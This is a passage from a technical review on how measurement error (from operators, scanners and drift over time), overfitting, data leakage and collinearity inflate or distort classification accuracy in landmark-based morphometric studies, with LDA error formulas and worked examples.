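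The choice of training set also affects conclusions about the site. Fox and colleagues counted only fossils that a classifier assigned to a species with a probability of at least 95%. The two matching training sets gave 24 and 17 such fossils, the same operator's Nikon sets gave 10 and 12, and the tilted set gave 4. The number assigned to the California vole ranged from 3 to 20. They treated a species as likely to be present if its share of the fossils was larger than the classifier's error rate. The California vole met that rule with four of the nine training sets, and the long-tailed vole with one. Without the 95% requirement, the California vole met it with all nine sets and the long-tailed vole with eight.

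### Differences between operators

The vole study had only two operators, with very different experience, so it can't show how much trained people differ. In *Is shape in the eye of the beholder?*, Moccetti, Rodger and colleagues (2023) had four operators mark up the same photographs of 291 young Atlantic salmon, using the same written scheme. The fish came from two Scottish rivers, the Spey and the Oykel, and the operators did not know which fish came from which river. After the researchers removed two outliers, a classifier identified the operator from a fish's recorded shape 83.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The operators differed mainly on the head, where the positions of several landmarks are a matter of judgement, and less at the fins, where a landmark sits at a visible junction.

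Each operator was consistent, though. All four marked up 20 of the fish three times. Differences between fish accounted for 67.3% of the variation in shape, differences between operators for 25.7%, and differences between one operator's repeats for 7.0%. Most of the error therefore came from the operators' individual habits, which an operator cannot detect by repeating their own work.

All four operators found the same small difference between the rivers. The river explained 3% to 4% of the variation in each operator's data, and a classifier assigned 70.9% of the fish to the right river on average. The directions of the difference found by any two operators were 17 to 28 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in the same 36-dimensional space would usually be close to 90 degrees apart. A habit that shifts every fish in the same way cancels out when an operator compares one river with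 the other.

Moccetti and colleagues then imitated two research groups that each study one river and later pool their data. They picked the two operators whose average shapes differed most, used one's landmarks for the Spey fish and the other's for the Oykel fish, and then swapped them. River now explained 11% of the variation in one arrangement and 21% in the other, and the average classification rate rose to 93.6%. The two operators' average shapes were 0.016 apart in Procrustes distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between aligned landmarks), while the rivers' were only about 0.007 apart. The two percentages probably differ so much because the difference between operators adds to the difference between rivers in one arrangement and partly cancels it in the other.

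The 93.6% rate was cross-validated, so a researcher who saw only the pooled data would think it was a good result. But the extra 23 points come from the classifier recognising the operator, just as a classifier of medical scans can recognise the hospital when one hospital supplies most of the patients with a disease. Those points would disappear if one person marked up new fish from both rivers. Moccetti and colleagues advise that every operator mark up some specimens from each group. Their figures don't include photography error, because all four operators worked from the same pictures.

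Operators in large studies usually share the work without dividing it by class. In *Procrustes-based geometric morphometrics on MRI images* (Daboul, Ivanovska and colleagues, 2018), three dentists divided the head scans of 906 adults between them and placed the same 15 landmarks on each scan. Sex explained 2% of the variation in shape, and the operator explained 6%. On the ten bone landmarks the figures were 1% and 7%, and on the five soft-tissue landmarks of the nose they were 5% and 2%. The bone landmarks were harder to place because dense bone gives almost no signal in an MRI scan, while soft tissue is full of water and shows up clearly.

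The ratio of women to men differed between dentists, with one marking up 102 women and 61 men and another 106 women and 163 men. To check whether this distorted the results, Daboul and colleagues repeated the analysis on a balanced subsample of 300 people and got similar percentages. They also had all three dentists mark up the same 20 women. Disagreement between the dentists accounted for 28% of the variation in shape in this group, and 32% for the bone landmarks. Each dentist's placement of a landmark was typically 1 to 3 mm from the average of the three.

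Operators affected size much less than shape. In the 906 adults, sex explained 57% of the variation in overall configuration size and the operator explained 0.1%, because errors of 1 to 3 mm are small compared with a whole face. A sex classifier that uses only aligned coordinates therefore leaves out the measurement that a change of operator affects least. The advantage is smaller for small structures; for the nose alone, the operator explained 7% of the variation in size.

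### Comparing scanners

Daboul and colleagues assumed that the scanner contributed little error, because earlier studies of brain scans had found differences of only 0.02 to 0.3 mm between machines. Shearer, Cooke and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of the device directly in *Evaluating causes of error in landmark-based data collection using scanners*. They scanned a single Tibetan macaque skull with two laser scanners, a structured-light scanner and a CT scanner, whose resolutions ranged from about 1.1 mm to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Nine researchers, from first-time volunteers to experienced anthropologists, each placed the same set of landmarks ten times on each scan, giving 360 sets in all.

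The type of scanner made no consistent difference to how closely a researcher's repeated landmark placements agreed. With all researchers pooled, the test for a difference between scanners gave p = 0.12 for the full set of landmarks and p = 0.88 without the six least reliable ones. When the analysis also allowed for differences between researchers, one laser scanner gave slightly more consistent placements than two of the other devices, but the gain was smaller than the typical scatter in any one researcher's placements.

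Shearer and colleagues measured how far each placement fell from the researcher's own average for that scan. This captures noise, but it would not detect a scanner that displaced every landmark in the same way, and that kind of displacement would affect a fixed classifier. The study therefore shows that a researcher can work as consistently on a cheap scan as on an expensive one, but not that a classifier trained on one can be used on the other.

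Researchers differed from one another far more than any one of them varied across repeated placements. For the left-side landmark at the widest point of the upper jaw's tooth-bearing ridge, eight of the nine researchers' placements were on average between 0.002 and 0.013 from their own mean position, in Procrustes distance. When Shearer and colleagues aligned everyone's data together, the average distance from the common mean was 0.032. Two of the researchers also placed landmarks on ten skulls from seven macaque species, and the disagreement among the nine about one skull was about as large as the variation among those species. Experience and in-person training made researchers more consistent, but Shearer and colleagues caution that training does not necessarily make them more accurate.

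### The same operator after a gap

Even one operator's measuring habits change over time. Cardini (2025), in *"Visiting scientist effect"?*, describes a study of men's skulls from sub-Saharan Africa. The team had measured 92 landmarks on skulls from many populations, and some years later they measured more skulls to fill geographic gaps in the sample, with the same operator and type of instrument. When they merged the two rounds, the skulls grouped by year of measurement instead of by population. Keeping only the 33 most precise landmarks reduced the separation but did not remove it. The team abandoned the study because they had not measured any skull in both rounds and so could not correct the difference.

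To measure the effect, Cardini used photographs of 58 marmot skulls, 32 female and 26 male, that had been marked with 26 landmarks about 20 years earlier, and marked them seven more times. Two sessions were on the same day, and the rest were on days 2, 4, 11, 41 and 121. Cardini compared the first of these sessions with each of the others. The systematic difference explained 0.2% of the variation in shape when both sessions were on the same day. It explained between 0.7% and 1.4% after gaps of a day to four months, with little growth over that period, and 3.0% after 20 years.

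The 3% bias was smaller than the random error of about 8%, but larger than the share of variation that sex explained in any one session. That share was only 2.0% to 2.6%, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. A cross-validated classifier trained on a single session identified the sex correctly in 52% to 64% of cases, hardly better than chance.

Cardini then combined females from one session with males from another, as could happen if a museum visitor measured the two groups on separate trips. With females from the 20-year-old session and males averaged over the recent ones, the classifier was right in 83% of cases. The reverse combination gave 72%. Both times, the difference between the sexes became statistically significant. Even combining females from the morning with males from the afternoon of the same day gave 72%, and the reverse gave 66%. With only 58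 skulls these rates are uncertain, but all four are higher than the rate in any single session.

The drift over 20 years inflated the difference between the sexes when females from one session were compared with males from the other, even though the drift was almost at right angles to that difference and so did not resemble it. If the average shapes of the two sexes in the two sessions form the corners of a square, females and males from the same session are one side apart, while those from different sessions are a diagonal apart, which is 1.4 times as far.

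With only the 13 most precise landmarks, the bias after 20 years fell from 3.0% to 0.8% of the variation, and the misleading classification rates fell from 83% and 72% to 66% and 59%. But this left out the whole region between the cheekbone and the base of the skull. Cardini also used a single set of photographs, so the figures don't include error from repositioning the skulls or changing the camera, and the total error in a real museum study would be larger.

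### Aligning a specimen that was not in the sample

All these studies compared specimens that were available at the start, but a classifier in use has to handle specimens that arrive later. Procrustes alignment makes this difficult because a specimen's aligned coordinates depend on the average shape of the sample, and so on every specimen in it. A new specimen therefore has raw coordinates but no aligned ones. Realigning the sample with the new specimen included would also change the coordinates of the original specimens, and the classifier's weights were fitted to the old coordinates.

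This is a practical problem for a phone app that the charity Action Against Hunger is developing to detect severe acute malnutrition from a photograph of a child's left arm. The app has to work offline and judge one child at a time. Medialdea, Arribas-Gil and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Morphometrics approach for classifying children's nutritional status*, keep the training sample fixed and align each new child to a single template. The software looks for the scale factor β, rotation Γ and shift γ that make

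‖βXΓ + 1γᵀ − T‖²

as small as possible. Here X is the table of the child's raw landmark coordinates, T is the template, and 1 is a column of ones, which applies the same shift to every landmark. The training sample has no further part in the calculation, so the phone needs to store only the template and a few small tables of numbers. It does not have to hold other children's data.

The researchers compared two templates. One was the mean of the aligned training shapes. The other was what they call the functional median, the arm outline of the real child that lies most centrally among all the outlines. In a small sample, an unusual child can distort the mean but has less influence on which outline is most central.

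The researchers tested the method on 410 children aged 6 to 59 months from the Matam region of Senegal, 202 of them severely malnourished and 208 well nourished. Each child's arm had 20 landmarks, 16 of which the researchers constructed geometrically from four points marked on the skin. In each round of cross-validation, they left out one child, aligned the other 409 from scratch, trained the classifier, and only then aligned the left-out child to the template. Researchers in the field usually align the whole sample once and then split it, so the test cases influence the training coordinates.

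Arm shape also changes as children grow. The researchers removed this effect by regressing the aligned coordinates on the logarithm of size and keeping the residuals. They corrected the left-out child with the regression coefficients from the training children. With the mean as the template, this correction raised LDA's accuracy from 75.9% to 92.7%, with 96% of the malnourished children and 89% of the others classified correctly. Using the functional median as the template gave 92.4%, and aligning all 410 children together, as is usual, gave 92.2%. These three results differ by at most two children, so the choice of method hardly mattered in a sample of this size.

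The choice of template mattered a great deal when the classifier kept all 40 coordinates instead of 36. Accuracy was 91.5% with the mean as the template but 45.1% with the functional median, which is worse than guessing. Medialdea and colleagues attribute the drop to collinearity, because they had calculated four of the outline points directly from the two landmarks marked on the forearm and wrist. Dropping those two landmarks solved the problem. But Procrustes alignment alone removes four degrees of freedom, which would reduce the 40 coordinates to the 36 independent dimensions they found in the data.

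The alignment may also explain why only the median failed. Every training arm is rotated to fit the mean, so one combination of the 40 coordinates hardly varies in the training data, and LDA can give it a very large weight. An arm rotated to fit a particular child has a slightly different value on that combination, which the weight turns into a large change in the score. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a child to the most common class among the most similar training children. It uses no such weights, and it kept an accuracy of 91.5% with the same 40 coordinates and median template.

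Medialdea and colleagues also simulated groups of 50 shapes based on gorilla skulls. When the two groups had different average shapes, LDA was more accurate with the mean as the template (87.8% against 81.9% in one scenario). When the groups differed only in how much their shapes varied, LDA was more accurate with the median (90.1% against 55.1% in one scenario). The second result needs caution because LDA separates groups by their means, so it should perform poorly when the means are equal. The high accuracy may be a by-product of the alignment, which shrinks a shape more the further it is from the template.

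Aligning to a template does not correct errors from earlier steps. If a health worker holds the phone at a different angle or places the marks differently, the distortion carries through to the score. The study did not test this, although its two rounds of fieldwork, with 240 children in the first and 170 in the second, offered a way to begin. In simple ratios of arm lengths and widths, the two rounds differed more than the malnourished and well-nourished children did. The researchers do not say whether the children or the measuring caused this. The accuracy of 92.7% came from leaving out one child at a time, which always keeps children from both rounds in the training set, so it does not show how a classifier trained on the first round would do on the second.

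## Overfitting when samples are small and variables many

The study of malnourished children had 410 arms for 36 independent shape variables, which is ample data for LDA. Other landmark studies have more variables than specimens. Mitteroecker and Schaefer described each of their 200 faces by 21 landmarks and 229 semilandmarks (points spaced over the surface between the landmarks), or 750 coordinates per face. They classified sex from only the first ten principal components, the uncorrelated combinations of coordinates that vary most. A linear classifier using all 750 coordinates could have separated the 200 training faces without error even if the sexes had been assigned at random.

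Each added variable gives a classifier another way to separate the training cases, so accuracy on those cases rises even if the variable is unrelated to the class. Accuracy on new cases rises only while the added variables bring more information than noise, and then it falls. For LDA, a short formula approximates both accuracies.

### The expected error of LDA

LDA estimates the class means and the covariance matrix from the sample. With p variables the matrix has p(p+1)/2 separate entries, which is 15 for 5 variables and 820 for 40. Each entry is only moderately uncertain. In a sample of 50, two unrelated variables typically show a correlation of about 0.14 in either direction. The harm comes from inverting the matrix, because LDA gives large weights to combinations of variables that vary little within classes. With many variables, some combinations vary much less in the sample than in the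 population.

Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, give an approximation for the resulting error. It assumes N training cases in each of two classes, normally distributed inputs and the same covariance matrix in both classes:

expected error on new cases = Φ(−(Δ/2)/√T)

T = (1 + 2p/(Δ²N)) · 2N/(2N − p)

Δ is the true Mahalanobis distance between the classes. With an infinite sample, T is 1 and the error is Φ(−Δ/2), the lowest any classifier can reach. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) traces the result to Deev in 1970 and Raudys in 1972.

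The factor 1 + 2p/(Δ²N) accounts for error in estimating the means. Even if two classes are identical on some variable, their sample means will differ, by a squared distance of 2/N on average when the variable has a standard deviation of 1. Over p variables the total is 2p/N. With 40 variables and 25 cases per class, that is 3.2, nearly as large as the true squared separation of 4 between classes two standard deviations apart. The factor 2N/(2N − p) accounts for error in estimating the covariance matrix, and it grows without limit as the number of variables approaches the total number of cases, 2N.

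*Combined Classification Error Rate Estimator for The Fisher Linear Classifier* (Gvardinskas, 2016) gives the error on the training cases as Φ(−(Δ/2)·√T), which multiplies by √T where the formula for new cases divides by it. The classes therefore look √T times further apart in the training data than they are, and the classifier performs on new cases as if the classes were √T times closer together. The table applies both formulas to classes with Δ = 2 and 25 training cases each, assuming that the added variables carry no information.

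| Variables | Covariance entries to estimate | Error on training cases | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 13% | 18% |
| 10 | 55 | 11% | 21% |
| 20 | 210 | 6% | 26% |
| 30 | 465 | 2% | 31% |
| 40 | 820 | 0.1% | 37% |

The lowest possible error is 16% in every row. Forty variables is a realistic number, since 22 landmarks on a flat photograph give 40 independent coordinates.

Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derived the error added by estimating the means and by estimating the covariance matrix, first separately and then together, and their results agree with the formula. With 40 variables, a classifier that used the true covariance matrix and estimated only the means would have an error of 23%, and one that used the true means and estimated only the matrix would have an error of 33%. An analyst who ignores the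 covariances would also get 23% if the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If the variables are correlated, ignoring the covariances also adds error, and whether it is still better than estimating them depends on the data.

For a given Δ, the error given by the formula depends only on the ratio of variables to cases. It is 21% both for 40 variables with 100 cases per class and for 10 variables with 25. With 500 cases per class, the error for 40 variables drops to 17%.

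The approximation closely matches simulation results. Gvardinskas drew 10,000 samples of 60 cases with 20 variables and compared each classifier's error on its training cases with its true error. In the simplest set-up, with equally common classes and one covariance matrix, the training error was 8.8, 12.8, 15.7 and 17.9 percentage points below the true error when the lowest possible error was 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The formulas predict 8.6, 12.7, 15.7 and 18.0. In the vole data, too, the training errors were well below the cross-validated ones.

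A mean estimated from few cases tends to lie further from any new case, and Wang and Jiang showed that this biases LDA against the smaller of two classes. With 20 variables, Δ = 2 and 50 training cases split into 40 and 10, their formula gives an error of 20% for new cases from the larger class and 35% for new cases from the smaller one when the cut-off is midway between the sample means. Their proposed correction to the cut-off brings both errors to 27% in this example.

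### Why accuracy on new cases peaks

In the table, error on new cases rises from the start because the added variables are useless. Real variables usually carry some information, and researchers tend to measure the best ones first. The pattern recognition website 37steps describes a well-known example, due to Trunk, in which each new variable separates the classes a little less than the one before. A classifier with perfect knowledge of the two classes would improve with every added variable, but one trained on a finite sample improves for a while and then gets worse, because the noise in each new variable's estimated weight eventually exceeds the information the variable adds.

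When the training sample is small, adding variables to linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can first lower its error on new cases and then raise it. Suppose there are 25 training cases per class and the variables are uncorrelated, with the first separating the class means by 2 standard deviations, the second by 2/√2, the third by 2/√3 and so on. Under the formula for LDA's expected error, the error on new cases is 16% with one variable, falls to 7% with about ten, then climbs to 12% with 30 and 20% with 40. If the class means and covariances were known exactly, the error with 40 variables would be 2%. The best number of variables therefore depends on the sample size as well as on the variables, and it would be higher with a larger sample.

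### High classification rates by chance

Archaeologists and ecologists often use LDA under the name discriminant function analysis and report the percentage of cases it classifies correctly. Kovarovic, Aiello and colleagues (2011), in *Discriminant function analyses in archaeology*, asked whether these percentages overstate accuracy. Using measurements of upper-arm bones from bovids (antelopes, cattle and their relatives), landmark data from African monkey skulls, and two simulated datasets, they found that adding variables can increase the separation between groups in plots made without cross-validation, even if the added variables are random numbers.

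If two classes are identical, Δ is zero, and the training formula gives an expected accuracy of Φ(√(p/(2N − p))) on the training cases. With 25 cases per class, a classifier trained on random numbers has an expected training accuracy of 63% with 5 variables, 79% with 20 and 98% with 40. Its expected accuracy on new cases is 50% whatever the number of variables.

Cross-validation removes most of this illusion, but a cross-validated rate still needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. In *Discriminant function analysis in marine ecology*, White and Ruttenberg (2007) simulated groups that did not differ and classified the cases using leave-one-out cross-validation. With g groups of equal size, the average success rate was close to 1/g, or 50% for two groups and 25% for four. The number of variables did not affect this average, but success rates varied widely around it when there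 were fewer than about 30 cases per group.

Unequal groups raise the chance rate. If one group is four times the size of the other, a classifier that puts everything in the larger group is right 80% of the time. White and Ruttenberg found that a classifier had to exceed 80% to beat chance when they set the prior probabilities in proportion to the group sizes. With equal priors, the chance rate rose only from 50% to 56%. A high accuracy rate can also be misleading when the new cases are unbalanced. In one of their simulations, 450 of 500 unidentified fish came from one of three areas, so assigning every fish to that area would have been right 90% of the time. A method that estimated the mixture from the new data identified 91.8% of the fish correctly, compared with 72.9% for a classifier with equal priors.

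White and Ruttenberg recommend a randomisation test, in which the analyst shuffles the group labels and repeats the whole cross-validation, perhaps 1,000 times, to see how often shuffled labels score as well as the real ones. For 119 young damselfish from three areas of the Galápagos, classified by the chemistry of their ear stones, the real labels scored 66.4% against 33% expected by chance (p < 0.0001). White and Ruttenberg also searched the literature on ear-stone chemistry from 2000 to 2005. Of 30 papers that used the method, none had run such a test, and only one explicitly considered the 1/g accuracy expected by chance with g groups. They nevertheless suspected that most of the published rates would have passed, so the omission may have misled readers less often than these counts suggest.

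### False separation in between-group PCA

LDA cannot run when the variables outnumber the cases, because the estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse. Many morphometricians instead use between-group principal component analysis (PCA), which has no such limit. The method takes the mean of each group, finds the axes along which the means differ most, and plots every specimen on those axes. Three means lie in a plane, so three groups need only two axes however many variables there are.

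Between-group PCA, which had seemed a safe choice, can separate groups that do not differ. In *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) applied it to random data, dividing 120 simulated specimens into three groups of 40 with no differences between them. As they increased the number of variables from 12 to 120 and then 360, the groups separated into distinct clusters.

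The cause is a mismatch in what the axes keep. The sample means differ by chance in every one of the p variables, and the axes through the means capture all of that difference. The specimens also vary within their groups in all p variables, but the plot shows only the part of this variation that lies along the g − 1 axes. For n specimens and uncorrelated variables, Cardini and colleagues calculated that groups appear to explain a share of the plotted variation equal to

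p / (p + n − g)

For three groups of 40, the share of variation between groups expected by chance alone is 9% with 12 variables, 51% with 120 and 75% with 360. Measured across all the variables, it would be less than 2%. The calculation uses no covariance matrix, so the false separation comes entirely from accidental differences in the means, which also produce the 2p/N in the LDA formula.

Correlations between variables reduce the false separation because they leave fewer independent directions in which the means can differ. Cardini and colleagues repeated the experiment with random data that had the covariances of real landmark datasets. In a set of marmot jaws, ten principal components held 90% of the variation, and the false separation was mild. A set of vervet monkey skulls needed 56 components, and the false separation was stronger. Real shape data nearly always have substantial correlations,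 so published plots probably exaggerate separation less than plots of independent random numbers do. If real differences exist, the method inflates them by an amount that is hard to predict.

Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, tested a fix in which they plotted each specimen using group means and axes calculated from all the others. They again simulated three identical groups of 40, with 4 to 720 variables, and checked how often a test for group differences in the plotted scores was significant. The test should be significant 5% of the time, and it was when applied to the original variables. On the ordinary plots, it was significant in 25% to 30% of runs with only four variables and in virtually all runs with 60 or more. On the cross-validated plots, it was significant in about 15% to 25% of runs.

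The repaired plots therefore no longer show separate clusters where none exist, but they still misplace the groups relative to one another. When Cardini and Polly simulated three groups whose means lay on a straight line, the middle mean appeared off the line, though by less than in the ordinary plots. They advise researchers to test for group differences in the full set of variables and to report how much of the variation in that full set the groups explain. The false separation does not affect cross-validated classification rates based on between-group PCA, because the specimens being classified were not used to compute the axes.

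### Cross-validation in small samples

A cross-validated accuracy from a small sample is close to right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. In the simulations with 60 cases and 20 variables, Gvardinskas found that the average leave-one-out estimate of the error was within half a percentage point of the true error, but individual estimates typically missed by 5 to 8 points. A classifier with a true error of 17% could easily show a cross-validated error of 11% or 23%. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation with 20 random splits reduced the typical miss by less than a point, because every split reuses the same 60 cases.

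Using fewer, larger folds biases the error estimate upward. Two-fold cross-validation trains on only half the sample, and the resulting 30 cases are too few for 20 variables. In Gvardinskas's simulations it overstated the error by 5 to 10 points. An analyst who compares two instruments by their cross-validated errors should therefore use the same number of cases and the same folds for both. Even then, a difference of five points means little in a sample of this size.

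Leakage, in which information about the held-out cases gets into the training, is a more serious fault. It makes the accuracy estimate too high however many folds there are. Choosing variables on the whole sample before cross-validating is a damaging example. Suppose a dataset has 50 cases, 25 per class, and 1,000 variables made of random numbers. A variable's two class means will typically differ by about 0.28 standard deviations, but the ten largest differences will be about 0.8. If the analyst keeps those ten variables and cross-validates a classifier that assigns each case to the nearer class mean, the estimated accuracy is roughly 88%, although the true accuracy is 50%. The estimate is too high because each held-out case helped to pick the variables on which its own class looks different. Choosing the variables afresh in every fold brings the estimate back to about 50%. The randomisation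 test also exposes the mistake if the analyst repeats the selection for every shuffle, because the classifier then scores about 88% on the shuffled labels too.

Aligning the whole sample before cross-validation is also a form of leakage, because the held-out specimens then influence the training coordinates. The protocol for beginners in *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics* (Viscosi and Cardini, 2011) aligns all the specimens before the statistical analysis. In the study of malnourished children, aligning everyone together made almost no difference to accuracy, probably because alignment does not use the class labels and one child among 410 barely changes the average. In a sample of 20, each specimen makes up a twentieth of the average, so this result may not hold for very small studies.

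Repeated measurements cause leakage if some of an individual's records are in the training folds while others are in the test fold. This could easily happen with Viscosi and Cardini's data. They collected two leaves from each of 22 oak trees in each of two places, and scanned and landmarked every leaf twice, which makes 176 records of 88 leaves. The measurement error was negligible, so the two records of a leaf are almost identical. If someone cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier on these data by leaving out one record at a time, it would match each held-out record to the other record of the same leaf and assign it to the right place nearly every time, even if the oaks in the two places did not differ at all. The leakage would inflate the accuracy of LDA less. With 44 leaves per place and 18 independent shape variables, the formula for random numbers gives a training accuracy of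 69%, and the leaky estimate would fall somewhere between that and the correct 50%.

Leaves from the same tree resemble each other more than leaves from different trees, so the analyst would have to leave out whole trees, not just both records of a leaf. For the same reason, an analyst would hold out whole hospitals or scanners when the classifier has to work in new ones.

### Models that fit their training data exactly

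Although the LDA results suggest that a perfect score on the training cases is a warning sign, modern neural networks often achieve one and still predict well. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) notes that such models stay accurate even when many training labels are wrong, and proves that some simpler classifiers can do the same.

One of these classifiers is a weighted nearest-neighbour method that predicts the class of a new case from an average over its neighbours. A neighbour's weight grows without limit as its distance from the new case approaches zero. At the exact position of a training case, that case outweighs all the others, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. A short distance from a mislabelled case, the other neighbours together outweigh it. The resulting errors are confined to tiny regions where new cases rarely fall, and with enough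 data the classifier approaches the best possible accuracy.

The LDA formula stops applying once the variables outnumber the cases, but an analyst can still train a version of LDA with a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions in which the sample has no spread. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) calculates the error of LDA on both sides of this boundary. The error spikes when the number of variables is about equal to the number of cases, falls as the number of variables grows further, and later rises again. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), researchers had described this spike for linear classifiers long before a similar one in neural networks became famous as double descent.

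Adding data can make a classifier less accurate. When Krijthe and Loog simulated two classes with 50 variables, the error rose as they added cases, until the cases outnumbered the variables. Each added case introduces a new direction in which the estimated spread is small and unreliable, and the classifier divides by that spread. Adding unlabelled cases raised the error even faster, because they do not improve the estimated means. Penalising large weights is one way to reduce this rise in error.

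A perfect training score is also weak evidence that a classifier is good. Dičiūnas and Raudys (2000), in *Generalization Error of Randomized Linear Zero Empirical Error Classifier*, calculated the expected error on new cases when a linear boundary is picked at random from all those that separate the training cases without error. With 20 cases per class and a lowest possible error of 16%, the expected error is 23% with 10 variables and 35% with 50. Exact fitting does little harm in some models and a great deal in others, depending on how the model behaves between the training cases.

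All these results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. A network that fits wrong labels without losing accuracy on images from its own scanner could still lose accuracy on images from another, and the theory doesn't predict how much. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* suggests a link between exact fitting and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to change the predicted class. If a model has small pockets of wrong answers close to ordinary cases, an attacker can search for them. A change of scanner doesn't target those pockets, so this is weak evidence that exact fitting makes a model fragile under an ordinary measurement shift.

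### Accidents of the sample and features of the conditions

Overfitting makes LDA give weight to variables that carry no information. With uncorrelated variables, their share of the classifier's total squared weight is 1 − 1/T. In the earlier table this share is 18% with 5 variables, 57% with 20 and 89% with 40. An ideal classifier would ignore these variables, so its predictions would not change however much a new camera distorted them, but the overfitted classifier's predictions depend on them.

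Suppose there are 20 variables, only one of which carries information, and a new camera shifts each of the other 19 by one standard deviation, up or down at random. The ideal classifier's accuracy stays at 84%, while the fitted classifier's, already reduced to 74% by overfitting, drops to about 70% on average. This loss is modest because the 19 variables are uncorrelated, so the camera's offsets are no larger relative to the spread of the scores than they were for a single variable. The fitted classifier's probabilities are affected far more, because its weights are too large as well as misdirected. The shift typically changes the log-odds by about 4, enough to turn a prediction of 50% into one of 98%. Even without a new camera, the calibration slope on new cases would be only about 0.26.

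Chance differences between classes shrink as the sample grows. If two classes have the same true mean on a variable, their sample means will typically differ by 0.28 standard deviations with 25 cases per class, and by 0.04 with 1,000. Cross-validation also detects these chance differences, since those in the training folds do not recur in the held-out fold.

A difference caused by the measurement conditions, unlike one caused by chance, is the same in every fold. Suppose a laboratory photographs one class in a separate session, where the lighting adds one standard deviation to an uninformative variable. If one other variable separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, LDA combines the two and reaches a cross-validated accuracy of 87%, compared with 84% without the lighting difference. When the laboratory photographs both classes under the lighting of either session, accuracy falls to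 81%. A larger sample from the two original sessions would estimate the false difference more precisely but would not reduce the gap between 87% and 81%.

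## Collinearity and the loss of accuracy when correlations change

With normally distributed inputs and a given Δ, sample size and number of variables, LDA's expected error is the same however strongly the variables correlate. Collinearity does most of its harm when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data. A new instrument can cause this correlation shift even if the objects are the same. Independent noise in two readings weakens the correlation between them, and a scanner that smooths its images strengthens the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

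### Why measurements correlate

*Collinearity* (Dormann, Elith and colleagues, 2013) reviews the causes of collinearity in ecological data. Most often, several variables reflect one underlying quantity. A springtail's body length, its weight and the length of the forked organ it jumps with all depend on body size, so a researcher who uses them to predict how far the animal jumps is using nearly the same measurement three times. In medical images, a tumour's diameter, surface area and volume rise together for the same reason. Proportions are collinear because they add up to 100%, so soil with more sand must have less clay or silt. Collinearity can also arise by chance in a small sample, or because there are very many variables, as in images that record many narrow bands of wavelength.

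Landmark coordinates correlate because neighbouring parts of a bone grow together, and because large animals tend to differ from small ones in shape as well as size. Dense sets of semilandmarks increase the correlation. In *High-Density Morphometric Analysis of Shape and Integration*, Goswami, Watanabe and colleagues (2019) measured the skulls of caecilians, which are limbless amphibians, and placed 148 points on the upper surface of one snout bone. A random 21 of these typically reproduced the differences between specimens with a fit of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, so most of the other 127 added little. The software also positions each semilandmark relative to its neighbours, which would make adjacent points correlate even if the anatomy did not.

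Procrustes alignment creates further dependence among the coordinates. Centring makes each specimen's x-coordinates sum to zero, so each x-coordinate is minus the sum of the others. If 21 landmarks vary independently and by equal amounts, centring gives any two x-coordinates a correlation of only −1/20, or −0.05. An analyst who checks only pairs of variables will therefore miss that the x-coordinates as a set are perfectly collinear. The same is true of the y-coordinates, and scaling and rotation add two more dependences that are almost exact. The covariance matrix of all the coordinates therefore has no inverse, so LDA needs a smaller set of variables or a substitute for the inverse.

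Alignment can also alter the correlations that remain. Goswami and colleagues simulated samples of 500 shapes, each with eight landmarks in two groups of four. Landmark movements had a correlation of 0.8 within each group. When all the landmarks in a group moved along parallel lines, alignment changed the correlations so much that a standard test no longer detected the two groups. When the landmarks moved in random directions, the test detected both groups easily. Adding landmarks or reducing the variation made little difference. The effect depended on how far the centre of the whole shape moved from one specimen to the next, relative to the movement of single landmarks, because alignment removes the movement of the centre.

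Goswami and colleagues think that parallel movement across a whole anatomical structure is unlikely, so they conclude that alignment will rarely hide a real grouping. A classifier is more vulnerable to the effects of alignment than their test, however, because LDA's weights depend on the size of every correlation, whereas the test depends only on the broad pattern. The Pinocchio effect also makes the weights hard to interpret, since a large weight on one coordinate does not mean that the classes differ at that point.

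### A pair of near-duplicates

Suppose that a classifier has to tell two species apart by the length and width of a tooth. Within each species, both measurements have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. Species A exceeds species B by 1 in mean length and by 0.7 in mean width. With two variables of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula w = Σ⁻¹δ becomes

w₁ = (δ₁ − ρδ₂) / (1 − ρ²)

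w₂ = (δ₂ − ρδ₁) / (1 − ρ²)

The numerators are 0.335 for length and −0.25 for width. Dividing them by the denominator, 0.0975, makes them about ten times larger and gives weights of 3.44 for length and −2.56 for width. The weight for width is negative even though species A has wider teeth, because teeth that are longer by 1 should be wider by 0.95 given the correlation, and those of species A are wider by only 0.7. A tooth that is narrow for its length therefore probably belongs to species A.

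The weighted sum is easier to understand in a different form:

3.44 × length − 2.56 × width = 0.44 × (length + width) + 3.00 × (length − width)

Length minus width has a variance of only 0.1 within each species, compared with 3.9 for length plus width. The species means differ by 0.3 on length minus width, which is large relative to its spread, and this difference accounts for 55% of Δ². The classifier is right in 74% of cases, against 69% using length alone and 64% using width alone.

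Near-duplicate variables can get large weights of opposite sign, but only when the class difference on one variable is smaller than ρ times the difference on the other. If the species also differed by 1 in width, both weights would be 0.51, and the two variables together would classify about as well as length alone.

A new camera now adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each measurement. The species' mean scores remain 1.64 apart, but the noise enters the variance of the score multiplied by the squared weights:

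1.64 + 0.1 × (3.44² + 2.56²) = 3.48

The noise triples the variance of length minus width, from 0.1 to 0.3, but raises the variance of length plus width only from 3.9 to 4.1. The variance of the classifier's score more than doubles, and accuracy falls from 74% to 67%. The predicted probabilities also become far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.47. A classifier that used length alone would lose less than one point, falling to 68%, and would now be the more accurate of the two.

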